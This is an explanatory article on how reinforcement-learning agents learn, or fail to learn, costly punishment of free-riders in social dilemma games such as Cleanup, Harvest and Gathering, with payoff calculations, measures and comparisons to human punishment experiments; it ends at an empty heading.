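# Costly punishment learned by reinforcement-learning agents in social dilemma games

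## The games, the learners and the measures

Costly punishment means harming another individual for its conduct at an immediate net loss to oneself. Economists have studied it in people for decades, often in laboratory games about a shared resource where a player can pay a fee to fine someone else. People do pay, sometimes so freely that the fines cancel out much of what the group gains by cooperating. This is odd if players are self-interested, because only the punisher pays the fee while everyone benefits if the offender improves, so each player would do best to leave the punishing to someone else.

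Since about 2017, researchers have looked for costly punishment in artificial agents that learn by trial and error in small video games. Much of this work comes from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The agents start with no notion of fairness or rules. Each tries to increase its score and can fire a beam at the others that fines them or temporarily removes them from play. Researchers want to know when agents learn to use the beam on free-riders (agents that take from a shared resource without contributing to it or restraining themselves), what a designer must first add to their rewards or algorithms, and whether the punishment then escalates, settles or dies out.

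### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of this work uses two games. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules described here. In both games, five agents move around a two-dimensional grid and earn points only by collecting apples, one point for each. Agents can also fire a beam, which takes a little from the score of the agent that fires it and a lot from the score of the agent it hits.

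In Cleanup the apples grow in a field, and a river lies some distance off. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apple growth falls in a straight line as waste builds up, and reaches zero at that 40 per cent mark. Each episode opens with the river already at the mark, so nobody earns anything until some agent leaves the field and clears waste with a separate cleaning beam. Cleaning pays nothing in itself, and while one agent cleans, the agents that stayed behind eat. (The paper's appendix gives the growth probability as 0.125 times the river's saturation, which would make a filthy river the most fruitful one. The main text has growth falling with waste, and so does *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), which uses the same game.)

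In Harvest, apples stand in patches from the start, and an eaten apple may grow back on its square. The chance of regrowth at each step is 0.05 if three or more other apples stand within two squares (counting horizontal plus vertical moves), 0.02 if two do, 0.005 if one does, and zero if none do. A patch that the agents strip bare therefore stays bare until the map resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

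The growth rates vary from paper to paper. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used higher rates and twelve agents, while Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of these games, used lower rates.

| Apples nearby | Hughes and colleagues | Perolat and colleagues | *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues |
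|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

A score from one of these orchards means little beside a score from another, even though all three descend from the same game.

Cleanup is a public-goods dilemma, in which somebody must pay a personal cost to provide what everyone shares. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which the resource already exists and agents cooperate by leaving some of it alone. One cooperative agent can do more for its group in Cleanup than in Harvest. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents, which received no reinforcement learning in the games, in variants of both with hidden rules. They placed one agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 among four running other companies' models. In the Cleanup variant, it kept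 cleaning the river while two of the others almost stopped, and the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. The Claude agent itself earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the Harvest variant, the same model soon gave up waiting for apples to regrow, and the trees were bare as early as in the teams that had never held back. These runs covered only three random configurations per game, but the asymmetry follows from the rules, since all five agents benefit when one cleans the river, but any apple that one agent leaves to help the trees regrow can be picked by the others.

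The games also differ in what a would-be punisher can observe. An agent that eats the last apple of a patch does so at one place and moment, in view of any agents nearby, whereas failing to clean the river doesn't happen at any particular place or moment.

### Agents that learn while the others learn

Formally, both games are partially observed Markov games. Such a game has a set of states, a set of actions for each of $N$ players, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward for each player. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions. "Partially observed" means that each player sees only part of the state. In the games of Hughes and colleagues, each agent sees a colour window of 15 by 15 squares around itself and picks one of eight to ten actions, which are moves, turns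 and beams.

An agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ after each observation $o$. Learning means changing the policy so as to increase the expected discounted sum of the agent's own rewards,

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an apple a hundred steps away counts for 0.37 of an apple now.

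Hughes and colleagues trained their agents by a policy-gradient method, asynchronous advantage actor-critic or A3C. A neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ turns the observation into action probabilities, and also produces an estimate $V(s)$ of the discounted reward still to come. After a short run of $k$ steps the algorithm compares what arrived with what the estimate had predicted:

$$A = u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} u_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

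Here $u$ is the reward the designer feeds to the algorithm. The weights then move in the direction $A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, which makes the action just taken more probable in similar situations if $A$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. So an agent keeps firing its beam only where firing tends to precede more reward than predicted, either within those $k$ steps or through a higher estimate at the end of them. Other papers use other algorithms, but their agents also learn from their own rewards. Perolat and colleagues, for example, used deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and mostly takes the best.

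Each of these agents is an independent learner, which trains only on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. That environment changes as the others learn, because each improvement in one agent's policy changes the distribution of the others' experience (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023, *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*). An agent may learn early in training that a thin patch of apples regrows if left alone. A few hundred episodes later, its neighbours have become better at finding apples, and it returns to find the patch empty, though the rules of the game have not changed. The proofs that single-agent Q-learning converges assume a fixed environment, so they do not apply here.

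After more than a thousand episodes of getting better at collecting apples, the agents in Perolat and colleagues' orchard game gathered, at their low point, less than half as many per episode as when they had moved at random.

### Fear, greed and the Schelling diagram

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the lone cooperator gets 0. Video games typically have no single action for cooperating, so Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, treated cooperation as a property of whole policies. They classified policies as cooperating or defecting by a measured behaviour (in one of their games, how often the agent fired its beam at the other), then checked whether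 the resulting long-run payoffs formed a social dilemma.

Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to any number of players. Let $R_c(k)$ be the average return of an agent that follows a cooperating policy while $k$ of the other $N-1$ agents cooperate, and $R_d(k)$ the return of a defecting agent in the same company. The game is a sequential social dilemma when these conditions hold:

- $R_c(N-1) > R_d(0)$: all cooperating beats all defecting.
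- $R_c(N-1) > R_c(0)$: all cooperating beats being the only cooperator.
- $R_d(k) > R_c(k)$ for small $k$, which is *fear*, or for large $k$, which is *greed*, or both.

(The original notation is defined over the number of all cooperators, not the number of *other* cooperators, so $R_c(0)$ would be a cooperator's payoff when nobody cooperates. Counting only the others fixes this and matches the paper's two-player examples.) Such a dilemma is also *intertemporal* if defection is the best policy over any sufficiently short horizon, as it is in Cleanup and Harvest.

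A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the two curves against $k$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, $R_c$ runs from 0 to 3 and $R_d$ from 1 to 4, so the defection line is one point higher throughout, and both fear and greed are present. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector gets 3, so the lines cross. Defecting is better against a defector but worse against a cooperator, so only fear remains. In Chicken, the lines cross the other way and only greed remains.

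Nobody can calculate the curves for Cleanup and Harvest, so researchers train agents to cooperate or defect and average their scores. Hughes and colleagues created the two types by altering the game so that some Harvest agents could not pick apples in thin patches and some Cleanup agents could not clean. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues trained cooperators on the whole group's reward and defectors on their own, then averaged over 30 episodes. They found fear in Harvest, where a single defector on an open map was enough to ruin the others' returns by taking the last apples. They found greed in Cleanup, where apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough are cleaning, an extra agent does better picking apples. A diagram of this kind shows a dilemma only between the particular policies used to make it, and different cooperative policies could change the curves.

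### The price of a last apple

The dilemma in Harvest shows up in a single two-by-two block of apple squares, far from any others, where every square is within two moves of the rest. Under the growth rates of Hughes and colleagues, when one apple is gone, its square refills at a rate of 0.05 per step, or one apple every 20 steps on average. When two are gone, each empty square refills at 0.02, for a total of 0.04. When three are gone, the total falls to 0.015, or one apple about every 67 steps. When all four are gone, none grow back.

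Suppose that one apple is left at step 200. An agent that eats it gains a point, and the patch yields nothing for the remaining 800 steps. If everyone leaves it, the patch takes about 92 steps on average to grow back to three apples. The group can then eat the fourth apple each time one appears, about 35 in all, and the last three as the episode ends, for a total of roughly 38 points.

If all five agents leave the apple, an even split of the 38 apples gives each more than seven. But if any of the other four eats it, an agent that held back gets nothing for waiting, which is the fear in the Schelling diagram. Discounting further weakens the incentive to wait, and the diagram, which plots whole-episode returns, leaves it out. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the default in Perolat and colleagues' experiments, the 38 apples arrive so late that they are worth only about 2 at step 200. An agent's share is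 then 0.4, less than the apple at hand, even if it can trust the other four completely. An agent alone on the patch keeps the whole 2, so it does better to wait. This fits Perolat and colleagues' finding that a single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably.

### Measuring what a group does

An individual agent's score can rise during training while the group's orchard dies, so researchers track several quantities for the group. Collective return is the summed game reward of all agents over an episode, including fines. Hughes and colleagues describe it as a sum, but their formula also divides by the episode's length, which is another reason to compare numbers only within a paper. They also count apples eaten, and the difference between that count and collective return is the reward lost to the beam.

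Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. With $R^i$ for the return of agent $i$,

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}.$$

Five agents with equal returns have an equality score of 1, and the score is 0.2 if one agent takes everything. The formula assumes that no return is negative, but a heavy fine can make one negative. If four agents have 10 points each and a fifth is fined down to minus 30, the score is minus 2.2, which has no sensible interpretation.

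Sustainability is the average time step at which agents receive positive reward. Steady eating through a 1,000-step Harvest episode gives about 500, while eating at an even rate that strips the orchard by step 200 gives about 100. Sustainability measures when agents eat, not how much, so a group that ate a single apple on the last step would score close to 1,000. For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues add the number of waste squares cleaned. Perolat and colleagues, whose beam removes its target for 25 steps, add *peace*, the average number of agents in play. Low peace means a lot of firing, but it doesn't show whether the targets had done anything to deserve it. Distinguishing punishment from robbery requires checking who hit whom, and after what.

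### Credit assignment and intrinsic reward

In the patch example, the loss is the apples that fail to grow, over hundreds of steps, on squares that other agents also visited. This gives a learning algorithm almost no information for credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss. Credit assignment is also hard in Cleanup, because an agent that clears waste must walk back to the field before it can collect any apples, and by then others have eaten some of those that its cleaning allowed to grow.

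Rewarding every agent with the group's total removes the conflict of interest but creates another credit-assignment problem, since an agent is rewarded for whatever its companions do and can do nothing while they work. Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off in *SocialJax* by varying how much a companion's apple counted relative to an agent's own. In Clean Up, the mean return was 0 when agents counted only their own apples, 1,780 when a companion's counted for half, and 970 when it counted in full. On the open Harvest map, where agents need only show restraint, full sharing did best, with a return of 420 compared with 67 for selfish agents.

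Changing what the algorithm maximises in this way is common in the field. An intrinsic reward is a term that the designer adds to the reward paid by the game, so that the agent trains on

$$u^i = r^i_{\text{game}} + r^i_{\text{intrinsic}}.$$

The added term can depend on anything the designer can compute, such as what other agents have recently earned. It can also arrive at the moment of the offence, hundreds of steps before the missing apples would lower anyone's score. Collective return still counts only the game's own reward, so it excludes any training bonus for punishing, and punishment affects it only through the apples saved or wasted.

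## What makes a punishment costly, and to whom

Costly punishment harms another agent, is linked to that agent's conduct, and causes the punisher an immediate net loss. For any zap, it therefore helps to ask whom it hit, what that agent had been doing, and whether the zapper lost by it on balance. It also helps to ask whether the target behaved differently afterwards, since that affects the value of the punishment, though it isn't part of the definition.

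Other kinds of zap can look identical on screen. Competitive zapping removes a rival, regardless of its past conduct, so that the zapper can eat the rival's apples. Paid enforcement targets offenders, but the zapper profits from the hit itself. Spite harms others regardless of what they have done, at a loss to the zapper.

Learning agents don't state their motives, so we can say an agent punishes another "for its conduct" if it zaps others more often when they have offended than when they haven't, in otherwise similar situations. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) made a comparison of this kind in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. In their games, an agent takes on the colour of the last berry it planted or the last pollution it cleaned, and tends to turn grey if it only eats. The researchers calculated how likely an agent of each colour was to get zapped.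 Finding similar situations to compare is harder, because the free-riders are also the agents standing next to the food. In Harvest, a fair test would compare zaps at agents beside the last apple of a patch with zaps at agents beside an apple in a full patch, where eating does little harm.

The loss must also be measured in game reward, excluding any intrinsic reward. Otherwise a well-trained agent would hardly ever punish at a loss, because it learns to punish only when doing so increases its total reward. In one of Vinitsky and colleagues' games, an agent gets a bonus of 1, the value of an apple, for zapping an agent whose behaviour it predicts the group would disapprove of.

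Because the definition is based on immediate cost, a fine that loses the punisher a point now but brings in ten apples later is still costly punishment, even though it is profitable overall.

### Four zaps

In Gathering, the two-player game of Leibo and colleagues, an agent can zap a rival that is walking towards the same apple. Two hits remove the rival for a set time, and neither agent gains or loses points from the hit itself. The zapper spends a few steps aiming, and its only possible gain is the apples it can eat alone while the target is gone. This is competitive zapping even if the rival happens to be a free-rider, because the zapper gains whether or not the target behaves differently when it returns.

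Suppose an agent in Harvest fines a neighbour for eating from a nearly bare patch. The punisher loses 1 point, the target loses 50, and afterwards the target leaves thin patches alone. Costly punishment can work in two ways here. Hughes and colleagues point out that in Harvest, keeping away from the punisher may amount to cooperating, since an agent that runs off leaves the apples to regrow. (In Cleanup, running away doesn't clean the river.) The target also learns from the fine to avoid such patches in future. If an apple is worth 1 point, eating it loses points on average once the chance of a 50-point fine exceeds one in fifty.

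This second way has a drawback for the punisher. Much of the target's learning shows up in later episodes, but the punisher's algorithm connects a fine only with rewards that follow it in the same episode. So the punisher may collect more apples in later episodes without its algorithm ever linking them to the fine.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, built a game in which agents are rewarded for zapping offenders. Agents forage for berries worth 4 points each, and one colour of berry is poisonous. An agent that eats a forbidden berry appears to the others in a different colour. An agent that fires the punishing beam at another loses 20 points and the target loses 35, but if the target has the offender's colour, the zapper receives 35. Its net gain is 15 points, or nearly four berries. The zapper is therefore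 rewarded for enforcement itself, whether or not the target ever changes its diet. An offender that never learns is a better source of points than one that does, although each offence can be rewarded only once because the mark disappears after the hit.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, call the assumption that punishing directly rewards the punisher "clearly unrealistic". But the journal version of the berry study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster and colleagues, 2022), gives a precedent. In medieval Iceland an official declared which acts were unlawful, and ordinary citizens could then take an outlaw's property without repercussions. The article also allows that the 35-point bounty for zapping might stand for an inner satisfaction instead. If the points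 are seized property, the zapper gains and the pair together lose 20. If they are a feeling, they don't belong in the game reward, so the zapper loses 20 points, the pair lose 55, and the zap is costly punishment. Köster and colleagues count the points as a transfer, which makes the zap paid enforcement.

Finally, an agent may fine a cooperator. In the berry game, an agent that zaps an unmarked agent loses 20 points and gets nothing back, while its target loses 35. In Harvest and Cleanup, the zapper loses 1 point whether or not the target deserved the fine, so this loss gives it no incentive to target offenders. Hitting a cooperator is misdirected punishment if the zapper mostly hits offenders, and spite if it fires at a loss regardless of what others do. Either way, the group loses points, and the target may learn the wrong lesson, such as to avoid cleaning the river if it was fined while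 doing so.

Some zaps are hard to classify as either punishment or spite. Hughes and colleagues tested agents with an intrinsic dislike of earning less than others in a game where one player starts in a better room, with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player could press a button that removed the richer one's uneaten apples. These agents pressed it, though they gained no points by doing so and the richer player was ahead only because of where it started. In Harvest, the same dislike would make an agent fire at whoever is currently eating most, which is often the agent ruining the orchard.

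### What the beams charge

Each research group has set its own costs for punishment. Tang and colleagues make the punisher lose exactly as much as the target, and they choose the amount for each game to cancel what an agent could gain by defecting.

| Beam | Cost to the zapper | Loss to the target | Immediate loss to the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 point, nothing for a miss | 50 points | 51 points |
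| Köster and colleagues (2020) | 20 points, with 35 paid back if the target is marked | 35 points | 55 points, or 20 if the target is marked |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | No points, but the zapper can't move on that step | First hit: a 25-step freeze and a mark. Second hit within 50 steps: 10 points and 25 steps' removal | Time, plus 10 points on a second hit |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.4 to 2.1 points, depending on the game | The same | 0.8 to 4.2 points |
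| Perolat and colleagues | No points, but time spent chasing and aiming | 25 steps' removal | Time |

The prices of Tang and colleagues are for punishment at full strength, and their algorithm charges both sides less for a milder offence.

In Harvest and Cleanup, each point an agent spends on the beam of Hughes and colleagues takes 50 points from its target. The target loses 1.75 points for each point spent in the berry game, and 1 point in the games of Tang and colleagues. Because punishers in Harvest and Cleanup give up so little for the damage they do, results from those games may not carry over to a game where punishing substantially reduces the punisher's own reward.

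The points taken by a fine vanish, whereas a timeout leaves the apples its target would have eaten on the map, where others can eat them or leave them to help more apples grow. Perolat and colleagues chose a timeout over the fee and fine of earlier experiments with people because they thought it more realistic for a sanction to act inside the game and not just on the scores. But a timeout always removes a competitor, so an agent has a reason to fire even if it doesn't care how others behave. A fined agent can go on eating, so the agent that fined it gains no apples unless the target moves away or changes its behaviour. Frequent fining is therefore harder to explain as competition for food.

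The two-stage beam of Vinitsky and colleagues can take both time and points from its target. The first hit only freezes the target, but a second hit within 50 steps deducts 10 points. The freeze makes a second hit easier, because the target can't move away for 25 of those steps.

### Two break-even points

Let $c$ be what a zap costs the zapper and $f$ what it costs the target. Let $G$ be the extra reward that the group collects later because the target changes its conduct, and let $s$ be the share of $G$ that goes to the zapper. The zapper comes out ahead if

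$$sG > c,$$

and the group comes out ahead if

$$G > c + f.$$

The beam used by Hughes and colleagues takes $c = 1$ from the agent that fires it and $f = 50$ from the agent it hits. The firing agent therefore breaks even if the fine brings it one more apple, but the group breaks even only if the fine saves 51. If the five agents share the saved apples evenly, $s$ is one fifth and the firing agent breaks even when the fine saves 5 apples. Any fine that saves more than 5 but fewer than 51 apples then benefits the agent that fires it and leaves the group worse off.

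This range includes the small patch from the previous section, where eating the last apple gave the group one apple and leaving it gave about 38. A fine that saves the patch gains the group 37 apples but loses it 51 points, so the group ends up 14 points worse off. The agent that fired loses 1 point and, if the group shares evenly, gets about 7.6 apples. At a discount factor of 0.99, however, that share is worth only 0.4 of an apple at the moment of firing, less than the point the agent loses. The fine is therefore a net loss for the group and for a punisher that discounts, but a net gain for a punisher that weighs rewards equally over the whole episode.

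The group's break-even point applies to each fine that an agent fires. If the target of one fine then leaves two such patches alone, the group gains 74 apples, which more than makes up for the 51 points spent. If all the agents have learned to expect fines and so nobody strips a patch, the orchard survives and the group loses no points to fines. High fines therefore waste points mainly while agents are still learning, provided that the agents don't later forget what they learned.

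In the berry game, by contrast, berries are plentiful and a poisoned agent harms only itself, because each berry then gives it 1 point instead of 4. The target gets all the benefit of learning to avoid the poison, so $s$ is zero. Without a bounty, no self-interested agent would give up 20 points to zap another, however much good it did. The group would break even once the target had eaten 19 berries while healthy that it would otherwise have eaten while poisoned. With the bounty, $c$ becomes minus 15, so the zapper gains even if $G$ is zero, and the group needs only 7 such berries to break even.

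### Leaving it to someone else

When one agent punishes a free-rider, the others also get their share $sG$, without losing $c$. So even when punishing is profitable, letting another agent do it is more profitable by exactly $c$. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which agents leave others to deal with the free-riders, just as the free-riders leave others to look after the orchard or the river. Tang and colleagues call peer punishment "second-order altruism" and warn that agents may avoid it because of its cost.

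The simplest of their games has numbers that show the problem clearly. Five players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot, which the game triples and splits equally, so that one contribution returns 0.6 to every player. Punishing costs 0.7 and takes 0.7 from the target. Suppose that a fine gets a free-rider to contribute once:

- The punisher pays 0.7 and receives 0.6, so it loses 0.1.
- Each of the three bystanders gains 0.6.
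- The target pays a fine of 0.7 and a contribution of 1, and gets 0.6 back, so it loses 1.1.

The group gains 0.6 points, but the punisher would have scored higher if it had not punished. If the fine leads the target to contribute twice, the punisher gains 0.5 points and each bystander gains 1.2. The punisher is then better off for having punished, but it is still 0.7 points behind the bystanders.

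Punishers in larger groups have more trouble recovering the cost of a fine. If $N$ players share the pot equally and the game triples it, a contribution returns $3/N$ to each player. With 50 players that is 0.06, and a fine would have to bring in 12 contributions before it repaid the punisher.

The fining beam of Hughes and colleagues largely avoids the problem. The group loses 51 points in total from each fine, so a fine benefits the group only if it saves more than 51 apples. An even fifth of that is over 10 apples, while the agent that fines loses only 1 point. Each agent should therefore be willing to fine even if it is certain that nobody else will. It would still prefer that someone else did it, but the larger danger is that too many agents fine at once. If all four of the other agents fine the same offender, the group loses 204 points to correct behaviour that one fine might have corrected.

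### People who pay to punish

The fining beam comes from laboratory experiments with people. Hughes and colleagues cite two of the best known as evidence that human groups can solve such dilemmas.

In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) put people in groups of eight and gave each person 25 tokens a round to put into a safe investment or a shared resource, whose return fell as the group put more into it. Without fines, the groups earned about 21 per cent of the most that the resource could have yielded them. When players could pay a fee to fine one another, but could not talk, they earned 37 per cent before subtracting the fees and fines and 9 per cent after. Fining raised earnings from the resource by 16 percentage points, but the fees and fines used up 28, so the groups would have been better off without them.

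In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) designed an experiment in which punishers could not gain money by punishing. They had 240 students play in groups of four. In each round, players received 20 units of money and could invest any number of them in a group project that paid each member 0.4 units per unit invested. Each unit invested therefore lost the investor 0.6 but raised the group's total earnings by 0.6. In some rounds, after seeing what the others had invested, players could spend one unit to take three from another player. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two players met again. A punisher therefore could not benefit if the punished player became more generous, and the punished player could not retaliate.

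In the notation above, $s$ is zero and $c$ is 1, so a self-interested player would never punish. But 84 per cent of the players punished at least once in six rounds, and in about three quarters of the punishments, an above-average investor punished a below-average one. In the last round with punishment, 39 per cent of the players invested everything they had, while in the last round without it, 59 per cent invested nothing. Each unit spent on punishing cost the punisher and the target four units in total, so the target had to invest seven more units in later rounds before the players as a whole were better off.

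These students came to the laboratory already disposed to punish free-riders, or at least angry at them. A newly initialised neural network punishes at random at first, and learns to do so regularly only if punishing brings it reward.

Ostrom and her colleagues also tried a version in which the players could talk once and then decide whether to have fines. Groups that chose fines earned 93 per cent of the maximum, or 90 per cent after paying for the punishment.

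## Self-interested agents: tagging rivals and failing to punish free-riders

Agents trained solely on their game reward benefit from firing a beam only if it gets them more apples. In 2017, Leibo et al. and Perolat et al. each gave such agents a timeout beam. Both papers call a hit that removes its target a tag. The agents learned to fire often, for reasons that had little to do with how their targets behaved.

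### Fighting over apples

In Gathering, an eaten apple reappears in the same place after a fixed number of steps. Leibo and colleagues varied this delay, which sets how scarce apples are, and the length of the timeout. In each setting they trained two deep Q-learning agents for 40 million steps. They measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired divided by the time both agents were in play.

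Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or timeouts were long, and much less so when apples were plentiful or timeouts were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

A rough calculation accounts for both effects. Suppose that apples regrow more slowly than one agent could eat them, so two agents split the supply equally. If one spends $m$ steps aiming at the other and the timeout lasts $T$ steps, it loses its half of the supply for $m$ steps and gains the other half for $T$ steps, so firing increases its total intake whenever $T > m$. If apples regrow faster than both agents together can eat them, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival, however long the timeout.

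Agents in Gathering zap rivals to compete for food, and a rival's past conduct doesn't affect the decision to zap. The game has no free-riders to punish, because no way of eating harms the future supply. An apple comes back after the same delay no matter who ate it or how many others are left.

Leibo and colleagues also worked out what kind of dilemma this competition creates. They treated agents trained with plentiful apples and short timeouts as cooperators and agents trained with scarce apples and long timeouts as defectors, then played them against one another. Most of the resulting dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An aggressive agent that meets a peaceful one can keep the apples for itself. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

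Changes to the learning algorithm also affected aggression. Agents that discounted the future less were more aggressive, probably because the extra apples arrive only after the rival has gone, though even these agents didn't learn to fight when apples were very abundant. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive. Hitting a moving rival takes some skill, whereas an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival. Agents with a larger store of past experience were less aggressive, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim.

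So a small network can have trouble learning even to hit whoever is in the way. To punish offenders, it must also be able to tell them from everyone else.

### An orchard saved by timeouts

Agents in Harvest can free-ride by stripping a patch, which ruins it for the rest. Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents in a similar open orchard, where each could fire a beam five squares wide that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. The group went through three phases.

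For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents moved at random at first and gradually learned to head for the denser patches. They gained nothing from the beam and quickly stopped using it.

By around episode 900, the agents had become so good at finding apples that they destroyed the orchard. At the worst point, no apples were left halfway through an episode, and none could grow back.

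From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and agents began using the beam again. They learned that when apples are very scarce, removing a rival lets them eat what the rival would have taken. With more training, they zapped one another at higher and higher levels of apple abundance. The number of agents in play fell steadily while the harvest rose to slightly above its level before the collapse.

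The orchard recovered because fewer agents were eating from it at once. If the others zap an agent once every 50 steps, it spends half its time out of the game, and if that happens to all twelve, the orchard has to feed only six at a time. When Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment with the beam disabled, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode, so the timeouts did protect the resource. But no agent had to take into account how the others ate, or eat more carefully itself.

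The peace score counts timeouts without regard to what the targets had done. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) came closer to measuring whether punishment hit those who had overharvested, using a Harvest game in which ten agents could zap each other with a timeout beam. An agent's reputation fell when others saw it take one of the last two apples in view and rose when they saw it leave one alone. Wu and Silva measured the share of zaps that hit agents with negative reputations. This share was lowest among plain deep Q-learners, which had no access to the reputations, and higher in all three groups that did. Some of that gap may come from timing. Reputations start at zero, so a zap in the opening steps of an episode lowers the share whoever it hits.

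Wu and Silva also found no recovery, so a group of selfish agents with timeouts doesn't always save its commons. The plain agents' average return peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to roughly 50, and the average step at which they collected apples fell from about 480 to 260. These runs lasted more than 5,000 episodes, well beyond the point at which Perolat and colleagues' orchard had begun to recover. The two experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters. For example, Wu and Silva's agents see five squares in each direction, while Perolat and colleagues' see twenty squares ahead.

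### Owning a piece of the map

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent settled in one part of the map, kept the others out and harvested there without exhausting the apples. It ate more per episode than any of the others typically did, while they depleted the apples in most of the remaining map.

The armed agent could safely leave the last apple on a patch because nobody else was likely to take it. It was in much the same position as an agent playing alone, which learns to harvest sustainably. In the notation of the previous section, its share $s$ of the saved apples is close to 1, and this doesn't depend on the intruders learning anything. This could be called punishing trespass, but the agent enforces a rule against entering rather than a rule against overharvesting, and a wall would keep intruders out just as well.

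Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam again and changed the map. One map had four walled regions with a single entrance each, another had three entrances to each region, and a third had no walls. A fourth had one entrance to each region, but the apples in one corner were packed more closely and so grew back faster. Returns were more unequal on the maps where a region was easy to defend. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the harvest for a long time.

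Where the four regions were equally fertile, the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes eventually lost its lead, but on the map with a richer corner, the others never caught up. Where the regions had several entrances or no walls, being first to learn gave no lasting advantage.

So much fighting also lowers the group's returns. Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to compare agents that zapped with agents that didn't. Early in training, after 500 episodes, each extra agent that didn't zap lowered everyone else's returns, presumably because it added to the crowd. After 3,000 episodes, an agent got a higher return by zapping, regardless of what the others did, so the stable outcome was for all twelve to zap, even though the average return was highest when only five did.

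Exclusion can also protect only a resource that already exists. In Cleanup, an agent that drives free-riders out of the field has the apples to itself, but no more will grow unless some agent cleans the river.

### Why the agents don't learn to deter

Punishment could also protect the orchard by deterrence, if agents left thin patches alone because they expected to be zapped for harvesting them. Independent learners face several obstacles to this.

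One is that the apples gained by removing a rival come sooner than those gained by deterring it. When an agent removes a rival for 25 steps, it can collect the extra apples during those steps, and at a discount factor of 0.99 they keep on average about 88 per cent of their value. An apple that regrows because a rival was deterred may come 200 steps later, when it keeps 13 per cent of its value, and any agent in the area can eat it. As explained earlier, the zap gets no credit for apples saved in later episodes.

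Then there is the randomness of early zaps. A target learns to avoid an action only if zaps follow that action more often than they follow the alternative. Let $p$ be the chance of a fine after eating from a thin patch, $q$ the chance after leaving it alone, and $f$ the size of the fine. Restraint saves the target $(p-q)f$ on average, so the one-in-fifty threshold from the previous section applies to the difference between the two chances:

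$$p - q > \frac{1}{50}.$$

Untrained agents fire at random, so $p$ and $q$ are roughly equal. An agent fined on one step in twenty loses 2.5 points per step on average, whether or not it strips the patch. At most it learns to keep away from other agents. Agents that fire learn only that firing lowers their reward, because their neighbours don't behave any better in return.

The order in which the agents learn makes this worse. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, the agents stopped using the beam while apples were plentiful, before anyone had become skilled enough to do much damage. By the time there were real free-riders, almost nobody was firing. By the end of the exploration schedule, these Q-learning agents chose at random on only one step in ten. With eight actions available, an agent fires at random about once in 80 steps, and the shot still has to hit the right agent at the right moment.

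Meanwhile, the targets are also learning. Leibo and colleagues' agents learned from a store of their latest 100,000 steps, or about 100 episodes, so when a target starts to respond to punishment, most of the punisher's stored experience still predates the change. By the time enough new experience has built up, the target may have changed again, perhaps by learning to dodge.

A final obstacle is telling who did what. In Perolat and colleagues' game, every other agent appears in the same red and the network sees only the current view, so it can't tell which of eleven red squares stripped a patch a few dozen steps ago. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent can't reward or punish past conduct it doesn't remember. They conclude that, in the two games they study, agents without memory can't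 maintain cooperation when they see only the current screen. A memoryless agent in Harvest can at best react to an offence while it is happening in view.

### Is the incentive missing, or does learning miss it?

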